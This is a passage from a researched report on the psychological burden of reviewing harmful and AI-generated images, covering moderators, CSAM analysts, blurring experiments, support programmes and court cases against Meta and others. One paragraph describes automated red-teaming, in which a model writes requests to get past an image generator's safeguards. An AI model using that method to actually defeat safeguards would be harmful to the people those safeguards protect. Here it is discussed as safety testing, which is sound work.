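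Even a fairly accurate analyst could often mistake real images for synthetic ones. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 new images are synthetic and that the analyst judges 90% of each kind correctly. The analyst would label 90 of the synthetic images as synthetic, but also 90 of the 900 real ones. Half of the images set aside as fake would show real children, while only ten synthetic images would lead to a pointless search. Because real images still greatly outnumber generated ones, it makes sense to treat a doubtful image as real, even though this wastes some police time.

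Companies seem to reason similarly. Ó Ciardha and colleagues say that some avoid labelling an image as AI-generated because they fear being wrong about a child at risk, while others lack the time or the evidence. Companies marked only about 11,000 files as AI-generated over the three years in which NCMEC's staff identified 158,000. This caution protects children but leaves hotline staff to do most of the sorting.

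A child may be in danger even when an image is correctly labeled fake. NCMEC knows of more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM from 2024 and 2025, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life. Altering a picture can also remove details of the room that investigators could have used to find where it was taken.

Some victims can tell whether a picture of them is fake. Children in Britain can report sexual images of themselves through a service called Report Remove. In the first half of 2026, they made 420 reports of pictures they believed were fake, more than in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Some of those pictures may not have involved AI, and an analyst still has to look at each one to decide whether it is illegal.

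Watermarks can help police identify some generated images. Amazon puts an invisible watermark in every picture that its own image models make, so that police can check for it. Finding the watermark shows that the picture came from Amazon's model, but an offender can use a different generator, so a picture without it may still be generated. The watermark also can't show whether the picture began as a photograph of a real child.

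The distinction matters in American courts as well. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution protects purely synthetic images unless they are obscene or show a real, identifiable child. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) concludes that deciding whether an image falls under either exception takes judgment about the context and can't be done from the image alone. Investigators may therefore have to find out who a child is even when they know the picture is computer-generated. British law bans the image either way, so prosecutors there have less need to prove that the child exists.

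### Does it help to know that an image is fake?

Knowing that an image is generated might make it less distressing to review. Someone who knows that the murder in an image never happened doesn't have to think about the victim's pain or family, or wonder whether anyone could have stopped it. But there is little direct evidence on this. The surveys of moderators by the Spence group, Gauthier and Abdelkadir did not compare the effects of generated images with those of photographs.

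The virtual-reality experiment with electric shocks suggests that knowing a person isn't real doesn't remove distress. But it had no comparison group who believed the woman was real, so it can't show how much knowing helped. Researchers could test reviewers more directly by showing them the same violent pictures, randomly labelled as real or generated, and counting their intrusive memories over the following week.

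The IWF's analysts give little sign of finding generated abuse easier to view. One described seeing new, generated images of a girl whose real abuse was already familiar, some of them more severe than the originals. Another said, "This is as far from a victimless crime as it gets". The IWF chose these remarks for a report arguing that AI-generated CSAM does real harm, and they are mostly about the victims. They don't show how the images affected the analysts afterwards, or whether a photograph would have upset them more.

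Knowing that the scene in an image never happened may be no comfort at all to an analyst who can tell it is fake because she recognises the girl. She also knows that somebody once abused that girl, and that offenders are still using her pictures.

Ó Ciardha and colleagues argue that AI-generated CSAM often involves real children. Offenders train models on pictures of known victims and alter photographs from social media, and teenagers use AI to make nude images of their classmates. The argument is strong in these cases, because a particular child has been harmed or could be, but weaker when the child is wholly invented. Some image generators were trained on datasets that contained CSAM, but Thiel confirmed about a thousand such images among billions, so it would be hard to trace a particular picture to a particular victim. Ó Ciardha and colleagues give other reasons for concern about images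 of invented children, including the risk that they make abuse seem normal, but these reasons may affect a reviewer less than recognising a face would.

Ó Ciardha and colleagues have heard of disputes inside technology companies, where some people consider sexual images of fictional children a lower priority for safety teams. If a company acts on that view, hotline analysts will have to review more of these images, and they can't assume that the children are fictional.

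Any comfort from knowing that an image is fake would therefore go mainly to the developer's own staff. A red-teamer who asks a model for a picture of a massacre knows that the massacre never happened, but a moderator who finds the same picture on a social network during a war has to work out whether it shows a real event.

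## What reduces the looking, and what reduces the harm from it?

Software can take over much of the looking, but people still have to label examples for it, decide the cases it can't and catch its mistakes. Protecting people from the effects of the images they do see has proved harder. Experiments with blurred pictures, calming pictures and mental exercises have mostly found small benefits or none, and the main study of a support programme for moderators had no control group.

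### What software can take over

Hash matching saves people from seeing a known image again, but somebody has to look the first time. Looser matching also catches altered copies, but it produces false alarms, like the million that Amazon had to review. Developers can avoid other images by not collecting them. Kale and colleagues mention lists of websites that host CSAM, which developers can use to exclude those sites from their training data. Excluding one site can keep out thousands of pictures without anyone viewing them, though it doesn't keep out abusive images on ordinary sites.

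A classifier can catch new images, but it needs labelled examples to learn from. One way to avoid showing people those examples again is to train it on embeddings, the numerical summaries that software makes of images. When a moderator removes a picture of a beheading, the platform can save its embedding with the moderator's decision. Engineers can later train a classifier on thousands of these records without opening the pictures.

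This spares people only the second viewing, since a moderator had to make the original decision. It also ties the company to the model that made the embeddings. A better model would summarise each picture differently, so switching to it would require the original pictures, which the company may have deleted. Engineers also can't easily work out from lists of numbers why a classifier makes strange mistakes.

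Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, thought that companies often paid people to label training examples separately, even though moderators' decisions already provide such labels. If so, better record-keeping alone would have spared people from looking at some of the images.

Vision-language models, which take a picture and written instructions and reply in words, can do the labelling. A developer gives the model a policy on graphic violence and a million pictures to label. If the policy changes, the developer rewrites the instructions and runs the model again, whereas people would have to look at every picture again. OpenAI labelled pictures in much the same way for DALL-E 3's output classifier, and people checked only a sample of the software's labels.

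How much harmful material checkers see depends on which labels they check. Suppose a million pictures include 10,000 harmful ones, and the model flags 10,000 pictures, 9,000 of them correctly. Someone who checks 1,000 flagged pictures will see about 900 harmful ones, while someone who checks 1,000 of the pictures the model cleared will see about one. Checking cleared pictures is therefore much easier on people, but a slow way to find mistakes. To find 100 of the 1,000 harmful pictures the model missed, checkers would have to look through about 99,000 cleared pictures.

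The error rate also depends on whose judgment counts as right. Tranchese's *What counts as harm* (2026) found that commercial image moderation treated pornography as legitimate entertainment unless someone gave it a feminist definition of harm. Checkers who use the same default definition as the software would miss this kind of error, however many pictures they looked at.

People are also inconsistent. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a model for spotting toxic comments scored 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.73 once researchers allowed for people labelling the same comment differently on different occasions. The test used text and an earlier generation of models, but developers still judge newer models against human labels.

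A developer that wants a violence filter can also ask an image generator for synthetic examples, so nobody has to search the web for real stabbings. The prompt can serve as the label, because a request for a picture of a stabbing usually produces one. But the generator sometimes draws something else, so a person or another model has to check the images. A filter trained only on generated pictures may also learn to recognize the generator's style instead of violence, and the developer can find that out only by testing the filter on real photographs that somebody has labelled. Developers can't use this method for CSAM, which they can't lawfully generate.

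In automated red-teaming, one model writes requests meant to get past a generator's safeguards and another judges whether the resulting pictures break the rules. The first model then revises the requests that failed. This could spare testers from having to think like an offender. According to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), an AI trainer who tested safety guardrails for Meta spent "days on end pretending to be suicidal or a paedophile".

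People would still have to confirm some of the successes and think of attacks that the model hasn't tried. Automation can also give them more to look at. A tester who makes 200 pictures in a day can see at most 200 harmful ones, but an automated run of 100,000 pictures, 2% of them harmful, produces 2,000. The developer has to check only a sample of those or assign more people to review them. Automation doesn't solve the legal problem with CSAM, since the images would be just as illegal if a program wrote the requests.

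### Do people end up with a smaller but worse share?

If software takes the easy cases, the remaining moderators may see less material in total but more of the worst kind each. Whether this happens depends on which cases the software takes. Suppose that users report 100,000 posts a day, 20,000 of them harmful, and that each moderator reviews 500:

| What the software does | Posts left for people | Harmful posts among them | Moderators needed | Harmful posts per moderator |
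|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100,000 | 20,000 (20%) | 200 | 100 |
| Deletes 70% of the harmful posts | 86,000 | 6,000 (7%) | 172 | 35 |
| Clears 90% of the harmless posts | 28,000 | 20,000 (71%) | 56 | 357 |
| Does both | 14,000 | 6,000 (43%) | 28 | 214 |

When the software does both, moderators as a group see 70% fewer harmful posts, but each remaining moderator sees more than twice as many as before. The company could prevent this by keeping 60 moderators instead of 28, so that each still saw 100 harmful posts a day. But a company that bought the software to save money is unlikely to pay more than twice as many people as the queue requires.

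Automation may also change the kind of posts that people review. Meta says that its technology works well on obviously graphic material, so software may delete the clearest gore and leave people with doubtful cases. Those could be less shocking but take longer to judge and require more zooming in. Platforms could settle the question by publishing how many graphic images each moderator saw before and after automation.

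Software has sometimes handled very little moderation without people. Park and colleagues cite X's 2024 transparency report, according to which people handled 99.75% of the more than 2 million hateful posts that the platform removed, and software alone handled the other 5,000 or so. This figure is a poor guide to how platforms handle violent pictures now, because it is two years old and judging hate speech depends heavily on context.

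TikTok and Meta have since cut moderators in Europe while turning to AI. The job losses don't measure how much looking the software has replaced, because the companies also moved some of the work to other countries. A platform can also reduce its moderators' exposure by reviewing less, but then users see what moderators would have removed. Culture Reframed, which campaigns against the harms of pornography, quotes Tranchese's warning that companies can use flawed automatic moderation to justify inaction while cutting labour costs.

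Some moderators would be glad to have a machine take over their work. Steiger and colleagues quote a reporter who said moderation was the first job in which several people had told her this. Others would miss the income, and former moderators in the African survey who hadn't found other work were more distressed than those who had. Many will probably go on to label data, which may include the same kinds of pictures. Steiger and colleagues also cite research on Reddit's volunteer moderators, which found that automation reduced their exposure to offensive posts but made them anxious about the software's mistakes.

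### Blurred, grey and half-hidden pictures

A company can make images less graphic for the people who have to review them. Meta lets its reviewers blur images and remove the colour, according to RMIT. Blood then looks dark grey, and wounds lose their detail. It is plausible that this reduces the harm to reviewers, but the evidence is weak.

*Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (2019), by the Google researchers Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, reports a trial on live review queues. Moderators worked with ordinary images for two weeks, then with greyscale images (76 people) or blurred ones (37 people) for another two. They could restore the original image when needed. Greyscale improved their positive mood, and they still caught the most violent images. Blurring irritated them and lowered their positive mood. Neither changed their negative feelings.

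These were moderators doing their real job, which is rare in this research. However, everyone saw the ordinary images first. They may have felt better with greyscale because they expected to, or because something else changed during those weeks.

Das and colleagues tried to give people more control. They asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for short paid tasks, to sort nine pictures each: three sexual, three violent or gory and three harmless. Each worker used one of six designs. Three of the designs heavily blurred the picture at first. Workers could reveal it with a slider in one design, by clicking on small areas in another, and by hovering the mouse over small areas in the third. The hover design blurred each area again when the mouse moved away.

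| Design | Accuracy compared with no blur | Workers who said the job would leave them emotionally drained |
|---|---|---|
| No blur | – | 40% |
| Fixed medium blur | 11.5 points lower | 30% |
| Fixed strong blur | 26.9 points lower | 19% |
| Slider | 4.5 points lower | 36% |
| Click to reveal | 1.6 points lower | 51% |
| Hover to reveal | 0.4 points higher | 18% |

The small differences in accuracy for the last three designs could easily be due to chance, and no design slowed people down significantly. Hovering looks like the best compromise, and Das and colleagues recommend it. Overall exhaustion scores were significantly lower with hovering than with no blur. Clicking itself seems to have been tiring.

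But participants had done the work for only about 15 minutes when the exhaustion questions asked how they would feel if they did it for a living. The groups were also small, with only about 30 to 38 people each, judging by the percentages. None of the interactive designs significantly reduced negative mood, although the slider improved positive mood. The experiment's evidence that people can work accurately while seeing less of a picture is stronger than its evidence that seeing less protects them.

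Newer experiments are more discouraging. *No Evidence of Protection* (McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues, 2026) cites research from the same group in which blurring and greyscale did not protect people. In the first of two experiments, 309 online volunteers judged 32 images, most of them disturbing. One group saw the original images, one saw them in greyscale and one saw them with a fixed blur. Afterwards, all three groups read dull science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came back to them. The groups had similar numbers of intrusive memories and similar changes in mood and anxiety.

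In the second experiment, 365 volunteers chose how to see the images. Seventy per cent chose the originals, and about half of those said they wanted to judge accurately. Most of the people who chose greyscale believed it had softened the images, but their anxiety rose as much as everyone else's. People who chose greyscale or blur also found their intrusive memories more distressing. Squeamish people may have been more likely to choose these formats, so the formats may not have caused the greater distress.

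People who saw blurred images said they put a lot of effort into imagining the missing details. That might explain why blurring didn't help, although the experiments weren't designed to test it. A fixed blur also differs from the hover design, where a reviewer can uncover a weapon and leave the victim's face hidden. Nobody in these experiments viewed disturbing images all day for months, so the results don't rule out a benefit in real moderation.

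Companies should probably offer these tools anyway, because they cost little and some people like them. But they shouldn't count a blur button as protection, or punish people for using it. A moderator whose bonus depends on accuracy has a reason not to use it. Letting reviewers avoid the picture altogether may be more promising. Das and colleagues mention that when Facebook introduced its blurring tools, moderators could sometimes decide from a post's text alone.

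### Calming pictures, imaginary glass and softer words

Other researchers have tried to change the viewer's state of mind instead of the images. In *Awe Versus Aww*, over 300 experienced moderators judged 200 invented text posts and saw pictures of baby animals or beautiful landscapes during their breaks. The pictures did little or no good. People who had moderated for longer reacted more negatively to the task, and the researchers thought that years of accumulated distress had cancelled out most of the effect. McDonough and colleagues instead describe the result as an increase in stress.

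*Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions* had better results with video. It tested six techniques in an online experiment and two controlled studies. Showing pleasant videos between the unpleasant ones reduced negative emotions, as did turning the footage into a cartoon. Park and colleagues add that the task with pleasant videos involved car accidents. A video of a baby animal may help someone who has just watched footage of a car accident but do little for someone who has reviewed images of abuse for years.

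McDonough and colleagues tested whether it helps to imagine bulletproof glass between yourself and the screen, as some journalists advise. There was some reason to expect it to work, because in a pooled analysis they cite of 100 studies, various ways of creating psychological distance had a moderate effect on emotions such as anger and sadness. They asked 100 online volunteers to picture the glass while judging 32 images, with three reminders along the way, and gave 102 others the same images without the advice. The advice made no difference to mood, anxiety or intrusive memories. The researchers concluded that nobody should recommend it to moderators.

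HateBuffer changes the material moderators see, but it works on text rather than images. It hides the group that a hateful comment is about and rewrites the insults in milder language. Moderators can click to see the original words. Park and colleagues split 80 people into four groups to moderate 100 comments for a fictional news site. One group saw the comments unchanged, one saw them with the target hidden, one with the insults softened, and one had the full system.

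People who saw altered comments rated them as less severe but felt no less tired or upset afterwards. In interviews, though, they described the system as a buffer that gave them time to prepare. Groups of about 20 people are too small to detect anything but a large effect, so the system may have helped a little. Accuracy was between 75% and 80% in every group, so softening the words didn't stop people from recognising hate.

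An equivalent for pictures would be a written description. A vision-language model could describe a photograph as showing a man with a severe head wound in a hospital, and the reviewer could open it only if the description wasn't enough to make a decision. That would reduce looking more than a blur does, but the reviewer would depend on the model to include the right details. We can't infer much from HateBuffer about how well this would work, because replacing the sight of a wound with a description is a bigger change than softening an insult, and some moderators find text harder than pictures.

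### Caps, rotation and someone to talk to

Gauthier and colleagues recommend limits on daily exposure, supportive teams, and training in coping and in questioning negative thoughts. They extend these recommendations to related work such as AI red-teaming. They based them on patterns in their surveys and tested none of them. The case for limiting daily exposure is the weakest, since hours of exposure did not predict symptoms in the surveys, although the surveys are a poor guide to the effects of very long hours.

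A cap on viewing time also has to come with a lower quota. If a moderator may view graphic posts for only three hours but still has to finish the same number, they just have to work faster. For freelance labellers, a limit set by one employer doesn't cover the hours they spend on similar images for another.

Rotation spreads the exposure across more people. Suppose two moderators in a team of ten see disturbing images every day and the other eight hardly ever do. If all ten took turns, each would see them one day a week. If exposure caused the differences in distress that Spence and DeMarco found at the entertainment company, rotation would leave the two much better off and the eight slightly worse off, and the team's average distress score would fall from 13.2 to 12.7.

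That seems a fair trade if the other eight agree, but exposure may not be the cause. With material as severe as CSAM, a single picture may be enough to do harm, so a small number of thoroughly trained volunteers working short shifts may be better.

Spence and Bifulco recommend teaching moderators about reactions to trauma and giving them care from people who understand trauma. They base this on similar jobs, such as emergency services and social work, where they say it has helped. The comparison is reasonable, but paramedics can usually tell a colleague or partner what happened that day, which moderators may not be allowed to do. In Gauthier and colleagues' international survey, moderators who had discussed their work with more people had fewer symptoms. Letting moderators talk about their work without naming users or revealing moderation rules would cost a company almost nothing. Counselling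 costs more and is of little use if moderators fear that their manager will hear what they say.

### What the TaskUs study can show

The most detailed evidence on support comes from TaskUs, an outsourcing company that runs a resilience programme for its moderators. Coaches and licensed professionals use games, role play and discussion to teach skills such as calming the nervous system. Moderators attend during paid working hours, and attendance was 80% to 90%. The programme draws partly on treatments for PTSD, which are designed for people who are already ill rather than for keeping healthy people well.

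Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, surveyed 311 moderators whose main job was reviewing highly graphic material. All of them answered twice, and 131 answered a third time. These are the average scores of those 131:

| | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months in the job | 2.3 | 8.0 | 13.6 |
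| Secondary traumatic stress (10 to 50) | 20.2 | 20.4 | 21.2 |
| Burnout (10 to 50) | 16.9 | 17.7 | 18.0 |
| Satisfaction from helping people (10 to 50) | 45.2 | 44.6 | 43.6 |
| Resilience (0 to 40) | 35.7 | 35.1 | 34.9 |

Secondary traumatic stress did not rise significantly, but burnout, satisfaction and resilience all got slightly worse between the first survey and the third, by more than chance would easily explain. In an earlier three-month study of the programme, which McDonough and colleagues summarise, secondary traumatic stress and burnout were stable, while satisfaction and resilience fell slightly.

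The study had no control group, so it can't show whether the programme protected people or whether their scores would have stayed much the same anyway. Savio and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that it would be unethical to withhold support from people at known risk. They suggest comparing different versions of the programme instead. A company could also introduce a new programme at its sites in random order, using the sites still waiting as a comparison, so that everyone would eventually receive it.

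Another problem is that participants had been in the job for an average of two months before the first survey, so some of the harm may already have happened. The paper describes the study as lasting 18 months, which is the period the surveys covered, but the people who answered all three surveys took part for an average of about 11 months.

The 180 moderators without a third survey matter even more. Their average secondary traumatic stress score, calculated from the published averages, was about 21.8 at the start, compared with 20.2 for those who stayed in the study. By the second survey, the scores were about 22.3 and 20.4. Some of the 180 had joined too late to reach a third survey, but others may have left because the work was making them ill, and Savio and colleagues don't know how many did.

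Even among those who stayed, a few people could have become much worse without it showing in the average. The change in secondary traumatic stress is statistically compatible with anything from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of 2.7. The scores were also more spread out at the end than at the beginning, as we would expect if some people had got worse while others improved.

TaskUs tests applicants before it hires them, so these moderators were not typical recruits. *Assessment of predictive validity of the Cognitive Adaptability and Resiliency Employment Screener* reports that the company's hiring test predicts burnout and secondary traumatic stress. A good test might prevent some illness by keeping vulnerable people out of the job. It would also make any support programme look more effective, since the people in it would already be unusually resilient. Screening doesn't reduce the number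 of images, and it gives an employer an excuse to blame the people it selected if they become ill.

The six people who wrote the wellness study all worked for TaskUs, which also employed the moderators and paid for their time in the programme. The researchers didn't run the sessions, and they reported the unfavourable results. In its publicity, TaskUs described the stable scores as "proving" that such programmes reduce the work's impact, although its researchers had ruled out firm conclusions about cause.

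The study's results still make a large average rise in secondary traumatic stress unlikely between the second and fourteenth months, at least among carefully selected moderators who had paid time for support and kept answering surveys. Many moderators are neither carefully selected nor given paid time for support.

### Which measures suit an image generator?

The people who work on an image generator meet harmful images at five points, and different measures suit each:

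| Where people see the images | What software can do | What people still have to do | What might make it easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling examples for a filter | Reuse old decisions, label the clear cases or generate lawful examples | Label hard cases and check samples | Hover to reveal; short sessions |
| Red-teaming | Write requests and judge the pictures | Invent new attacks and confirm some successes | Prepared lists of requests; a choice of topics |
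| Rating outputs | Remove harmful pictures before raters see them | Rate whatever the filter lets through | A clear warning; full pay for people who stop |
| Checking flagged outputs | Block clear violations without review | Decide appeals and doubtful ages | A written description first; sorting by category |
| Handling reports | Match known images and group similar ones | Look at new images | Trained staff; no unrelated gore in the queue |

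Exposure is probably easiest to reduce in rating. A developer that already has an output filter can run it before its raters see any pictures. If 1% of a million pictures are harmful and the filter catches 90% of those, raters will see 1,000 harmful pictures instead of 10,000. The developer also loses the harmless pictures that the filter wrongly removes, but it can generate more. This wouldn't have helped xAI's annotators much, because the company wanted them to label explicit pictures.

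Developers use people for red-teaming and appeals because they don't trust the software, so this work is harder to automate. They can still limit how many harmful images people see. A tester who has confirmed 20 pictures of the same kind of torture learns little from the next 200, so the developer could set a limit in advance and fix the model before anyone looks at more.

Developers could also reduce the viewing by sharing labels and embeddings, much as companies already share hashes of CSAM. If ten developers each have people label 10,000 violent pictures for a filter, reviewers view 100,000 pictures in total. Sharing one set of 10,000 would avoid up to 90,000 of those viewings. The developers would need to agree on a model for making the embeddings, and each would still have to label some pictures of its own because their rules on violence differ.

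## What do companies owe reviewers, and who enforces it?

Employers generally have to keep their workers reasonably safe, and in many countries that includes their mental health. But most reviewers work for vendors, so the biggest lawsuits are about whether the technology company also owes the reviewers anything. Facebook has paid a large settlement in the United States, a Spanish court has recognised one moderator's illness as work-related, and Kenyan judges have allowed moderators to sue Meta. No court anywhere appears to have issued a final judgment ordering a technology company to compensate a vendor's workers for trauma.

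To win a negligence claim, a reviewer who becomes ill has to show that a company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused the illness. Workplace-safety laws require precautions whether or not anyone is ill, and both inspectors and courts can enforce them. A reviewer can also ask a public or private insurance scheme to recognise the illness as a work injury, which usually means proving that the job caused it, but not that anyone was at fault. In the United States, workers covered by such a scheme usually can't sue their employer for negligence.

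### The Facebook settlement

Selena Scola reviewed posts at Facebook's California offices for about eight months, but she worked for a staffing company, Pro Unlimited. She sued both companies in September 2018. Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2018) alleged that the work had given her PTSD, and that touching a computer mouse or entering a cold building could trigger symptoms.

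Facebook had never employed her, so her lawyers relied on California's "retained control" rule. Under that rule, a company that hires a contractor is liable to the contractor's employees if it keeps control over safety conditions and contributes to an injury by using that control carelessly. Her lawyers argued that Facebook was responsible for making the work safe because it directed how the moderators worked.

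The complaint also relied on the industry's own advice. In 2015 the Technology Coalition, a group that Facebook helped create, published a guidebook for companies whose staff handle CSAM. It recommended mandatory counselling, a right to opt out of viewing such images and no more than four hours of disturbing material in a row. It also advised against showing staff CSAM in the last hour of their working day. Companies didn't have to follow this advice, but a voluntary standard can still help a negligence claim because it shows that the industry knew about the danger and what to do about it.

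Williams explains in *Three Brave Content Moderators Take On Facebook On Behalf Of Thousands* that he and the moderators' other lawyers asked for a fund for testing and treatment to keep the claims out of the workers' compensation system. Facebook's lawyers insisted that the moderators had no legal claim, but the company later asked for settlement talks. As a result, no court decided whether Facebook had kept control over safety or whether the images had made anyone ill.

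The two sides settled in 2020, and a judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2021. Facebook agreed to pay $52 million for more than 14,000 moderators in four states. According to PR Newswire's *Facebook To Pay $52 Million To Class Of Content Moderators* (2021), a release from the moderators' lawyers, each moderator would get at least $1,000. Those with a diagnosis linked to the work would get more for treatment, and could receive up to $50,000 in damages if enough money remained.

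The total is about $3,700 per person. The minimum payments would take at least $14 million, leaving at most $38 million. Even if all of that went to damages, only 760 people, about 5% of the group, could receive the full $50,000. Facebook also had to improve its viewing tools and make its vendors provide sessions with licensed counsellors, but only for moderation done in the United States.

### Is Meta the employer in Kenya?

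Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook content for Sama in Nairobi, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. His allegations included human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and union-busting. Meta replied that Kenyan courts had no power over companies based in the United States and Ireland. Nothias, a researcher at New York University, writes that a judge rejected that argument in February 2023, partly because Meta offers its products in Kenya and earns advertising revenue there.

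The larger group of moderators, now 185 people, sued in March 2023 after Sama closed its moderation site. They alleged that they were unfairly dismissed and that Meta had told its next vendor, Majorel, not to hire them. They also say that their medical cover was inadequate, and one figure for it in the court papers is about 50,000 shillings ($390). News Central's *Former Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Over Mental Health* reports that they want 50 million shillings (about $390,000) each for mental distress, and further sums for forced labour and discrimination.

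A judge called Meta the moderators' "true employer", partly because they used Meta's software to review posts. In June 2023 the court ordered Sama to keep paying the moderators and ordered Meta to provide medical and psychiatric care. These interim orders apply only until a court decides the case. Mediation failed later that year, and the moderators' lawyer accused the companies of stalling. In December 2023 the court refused to hold Meta in contempt.

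Meta lost its appeal over jurisdiction in September 2024, Musambi reported for the Associated Press in *Kenya* (2024). The decision let both cases go ahead but didn't settle who was right. In February 2026 the labour court postponed a ruling in the group's case, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*, and the Centre reports the same delay in Motaung's. Meta still denies being the moderators' employer. Meta, Sama and Majorel also say they had professionals on site to look after moderators' mental health. If the group's case reaches trial, the psychiatric reports on 144 of its members will probably be the main medical evidence.

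Both the American and the Kenyan arguments depend on how much control the technology company had. That makes sense, because a client that writes the rules and supplies the software also determines much of what moderators see and how fast they have to work. But it also gives companies a reason to avoid control that would help workers, since a client that demands good counselling and inspects it may look more like an employer than one that leaves everything to the vendor. Courts or legislators could remove this incentive by making clients responsible for dangerous work they outsource, regardless of how closely they supervise it.

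### What courts have decided in Spain

In January 2024, a Barcelona court upheld a decision by Spain's social security agency that a content moderator needed psychiatric treatment because of his job. He had reviewed Facebook posts, including beheadings, torture and suicides, between 2018 and 2020. His employer, a local subsidiary of Telus, had disputed the decision.

A Spanish court ruled that a Facebook moderator's mental trauma was work-related, which entitled him to extra sick pay. His lawyer said the ruling was the first of its kind in Spain, according to Insurance Journal's *Spanish Court Rules Facebook Moderator Suffered Work-Related Mental Trauma* (2024). EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows work-injury insurance in Europe, reports that the court described exposure to violent and illegal content as a "psychosocial risk". Telus said it would appeal. Meta was not a party, so the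 case did not test its responsibility.

A small Spanish union, FIST, is trying to hold Meta responsible for the 2,062 dismissals at Telus in Barcelona. In September 2026 it asked a court to cancel them. The Straits Times reports that FIST called the dismissals retaliation against workers who had taken legal action, some of them over the psychological effects of the job. The union says Meta and Telus operated as a single "corporate network". Meta's lawyer called the relationship "purely commercial", and both companies said the job losses had economic causes. According to Barna News, the court has paused its ruling while it seeks the contract between the two companies, which may show how much control Meta had.

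Other claims are smaller or newer. Williams describes the case against YouTube, and Michigan Public (2022) describes the American case against TikTok. Context's *'Bosses see us as machines'* mentions lawsuits in Ghana. Catalan News (2025) reported two further claims in Barcelona, one in April and one in July.

| Who is claiming | Claim | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube moderators, United States, 2020 | YouTube failed to protect them from mental harm | Settlement of about $4.3 million, plus workplace measures valued at $3.9 million; preliminary approval in 2022 |
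| Two TikTok moderators, United States, 2022 | Negligence and breach of California labour law | Allegations; case ongoing in 2023 |
| One TikTok moderator at Majorel, Barcelona, 2025 | Managers knew that the work was making people ill | Allegations |
| 344 Meta moderators, Barcelona, 2025 | Severe mental injury; up to €100,000 each | Allegations |
| Moderators in Ghana | Breaches of workers' rights by Meta | Allegations |

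### Should moderators' trauma count as an occupational disease?

It is difficult to prove that images caused a particular moderator's illness, even if the images clearly harm moderators as a group. In the Seattle study, 26.3% of moderators and 15.4% of the comparison group passed the questionnaire's cut-off for PTSD. If the work caused the whole difference, it would explain about 41% of the moderators' high scores. Many civil courts ask whether the job was more likely than not the cause, which means a probability above 50%, so no moderator could win on statistics like these alone.

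Claimants therefore need evidence about themselves. Nightmares about a particular video point strongly to the work as the cause, whereas low mood or poor sleep could have many causes. Medical records from before the job would help, but few recruits have a psychiatric assessment. Secrecy agreements can also discourage claimants from describing their work. Scola's complaint left out details of hers because she feared that Facebook would use such an agreement against her.

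Many countries keep a list of occupational diseases, and a worker with a listed disease who did the relevant kind of work often doesn't have to prove that the job caused it. India's list includes asbestosis and lead poisoning but not PTSD. LiveLaw's *How India's Labour Laws Fail To Protect Workers Behind AI Content Moderation* argues that this omission denies moderators compensation and employer-paid psychiatric care.

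*OSH, Mental Health & Content Moderation in India*, a November 2025 article by Vyas published by Wolters Kluwer, argues that the law should require employers to protect moderators from disturbing material. India has long had separate safety rules for mines, factories and docks because each has its own dangers, and disturbing material is the obvious danger in moderation. But India's new workplace-safety code covers only physical injury, and its duties towards contract workers apply only at workplaces with 50 or more of them. Disability law covers mental illness, but it helps people only after they become ill, and stigma keeps many from getting that help.

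The Indian Supreme Court held in 2025 that mental health is part of the constitutional right to life. The case concerned students, and the court issued rules for schools and colleges. Vyas thinks the same reasoning should apply to workplaces. That is plausible, but no court has to extend it to moderators.

Adding PTSD to the list seems reasonable if the law requires a clinical diagnosis and a record of regular exposure, and lets the employer present evidence of another cause. Employers know what their staff have viewed, and workers often can't prove it. The DSM-5 already accepts work-related exposure to images as a possible cause of PTSD. The limits are needed because PTSD has many causes, unlike asbestosis, which has one. If judges assumed that the job had caused every high score in Seattle, employers would pay for more illness that they didn't cause than illness that they did. The argument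 for listing depression is much weaker, because depression is common in people who have never reviewed harmful images.

### Do the same duties cover people who work on image generators?

An employer's duties depend on the danger and on who controls the work, not on whether a picture came from a user or a generator. A developer that employs red-teamers or annotators directly should therefore owe them the same care that a platform owes its moderators. xAI's waiver, which warned workers that the material might traumatise them, could help either side in court because it shows that both the workers and the company knew about the danger.

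Freelancers are harder to protect because workplace-safety and insurance laws often cover only employees. An employer could also argue that a generated picture of an invented murder doesn't count as a traumatic exposure under the DSM-5.

Nobody who labelled, tested or reviewed images for an image generator appears to have sued over what they saw. The closest case is a new one in Kenya. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026) describes claims by former Sama workers whose job included labelling images, video and sound for Meta's AI. Some of the footage came from Meta's smart glasses. The labels seem to have been for AI that interprets what a camera sees, rather than AI that makes pictures.

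One claimant says that everything on his screen on his first day was sexual, that his job description hadn't mentioned this, and that when he protested the company gave him a secrecy agreement to sign. He says he later saw sexual and violent material involving teenagers, as well as shootings and a strangling filmed through the glasses, and that he had no support. Muthoni reports no response from Meta or Sama to the allegations in this suit.

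The workers want the court to cancel the secrecy agreement, which has no end date, and to order compensation. Muthoni gives the total claim as 3.6 billion shillings, about $28 million, but also reports a claim of 100 million each, which would be 3 billion for 30 people. The claimant lost his job on 30 April 2026 and says he was dismissed to stop complaints. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama had announced 1,108 redundancies earlier that month after losing a Meta contract. The lost contract could explain why Sama dismissed him, though it doesn't explain why Meta ended the contract.

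Practical obstacles may keep people who work on image generators from suing. Someone who labelled pictures for two weeks through a subcontractor may not know which company the pictures were for. A freelancer with symptoms may have had five clients that year, and each client can blame the others.

### When the person in the picture sues

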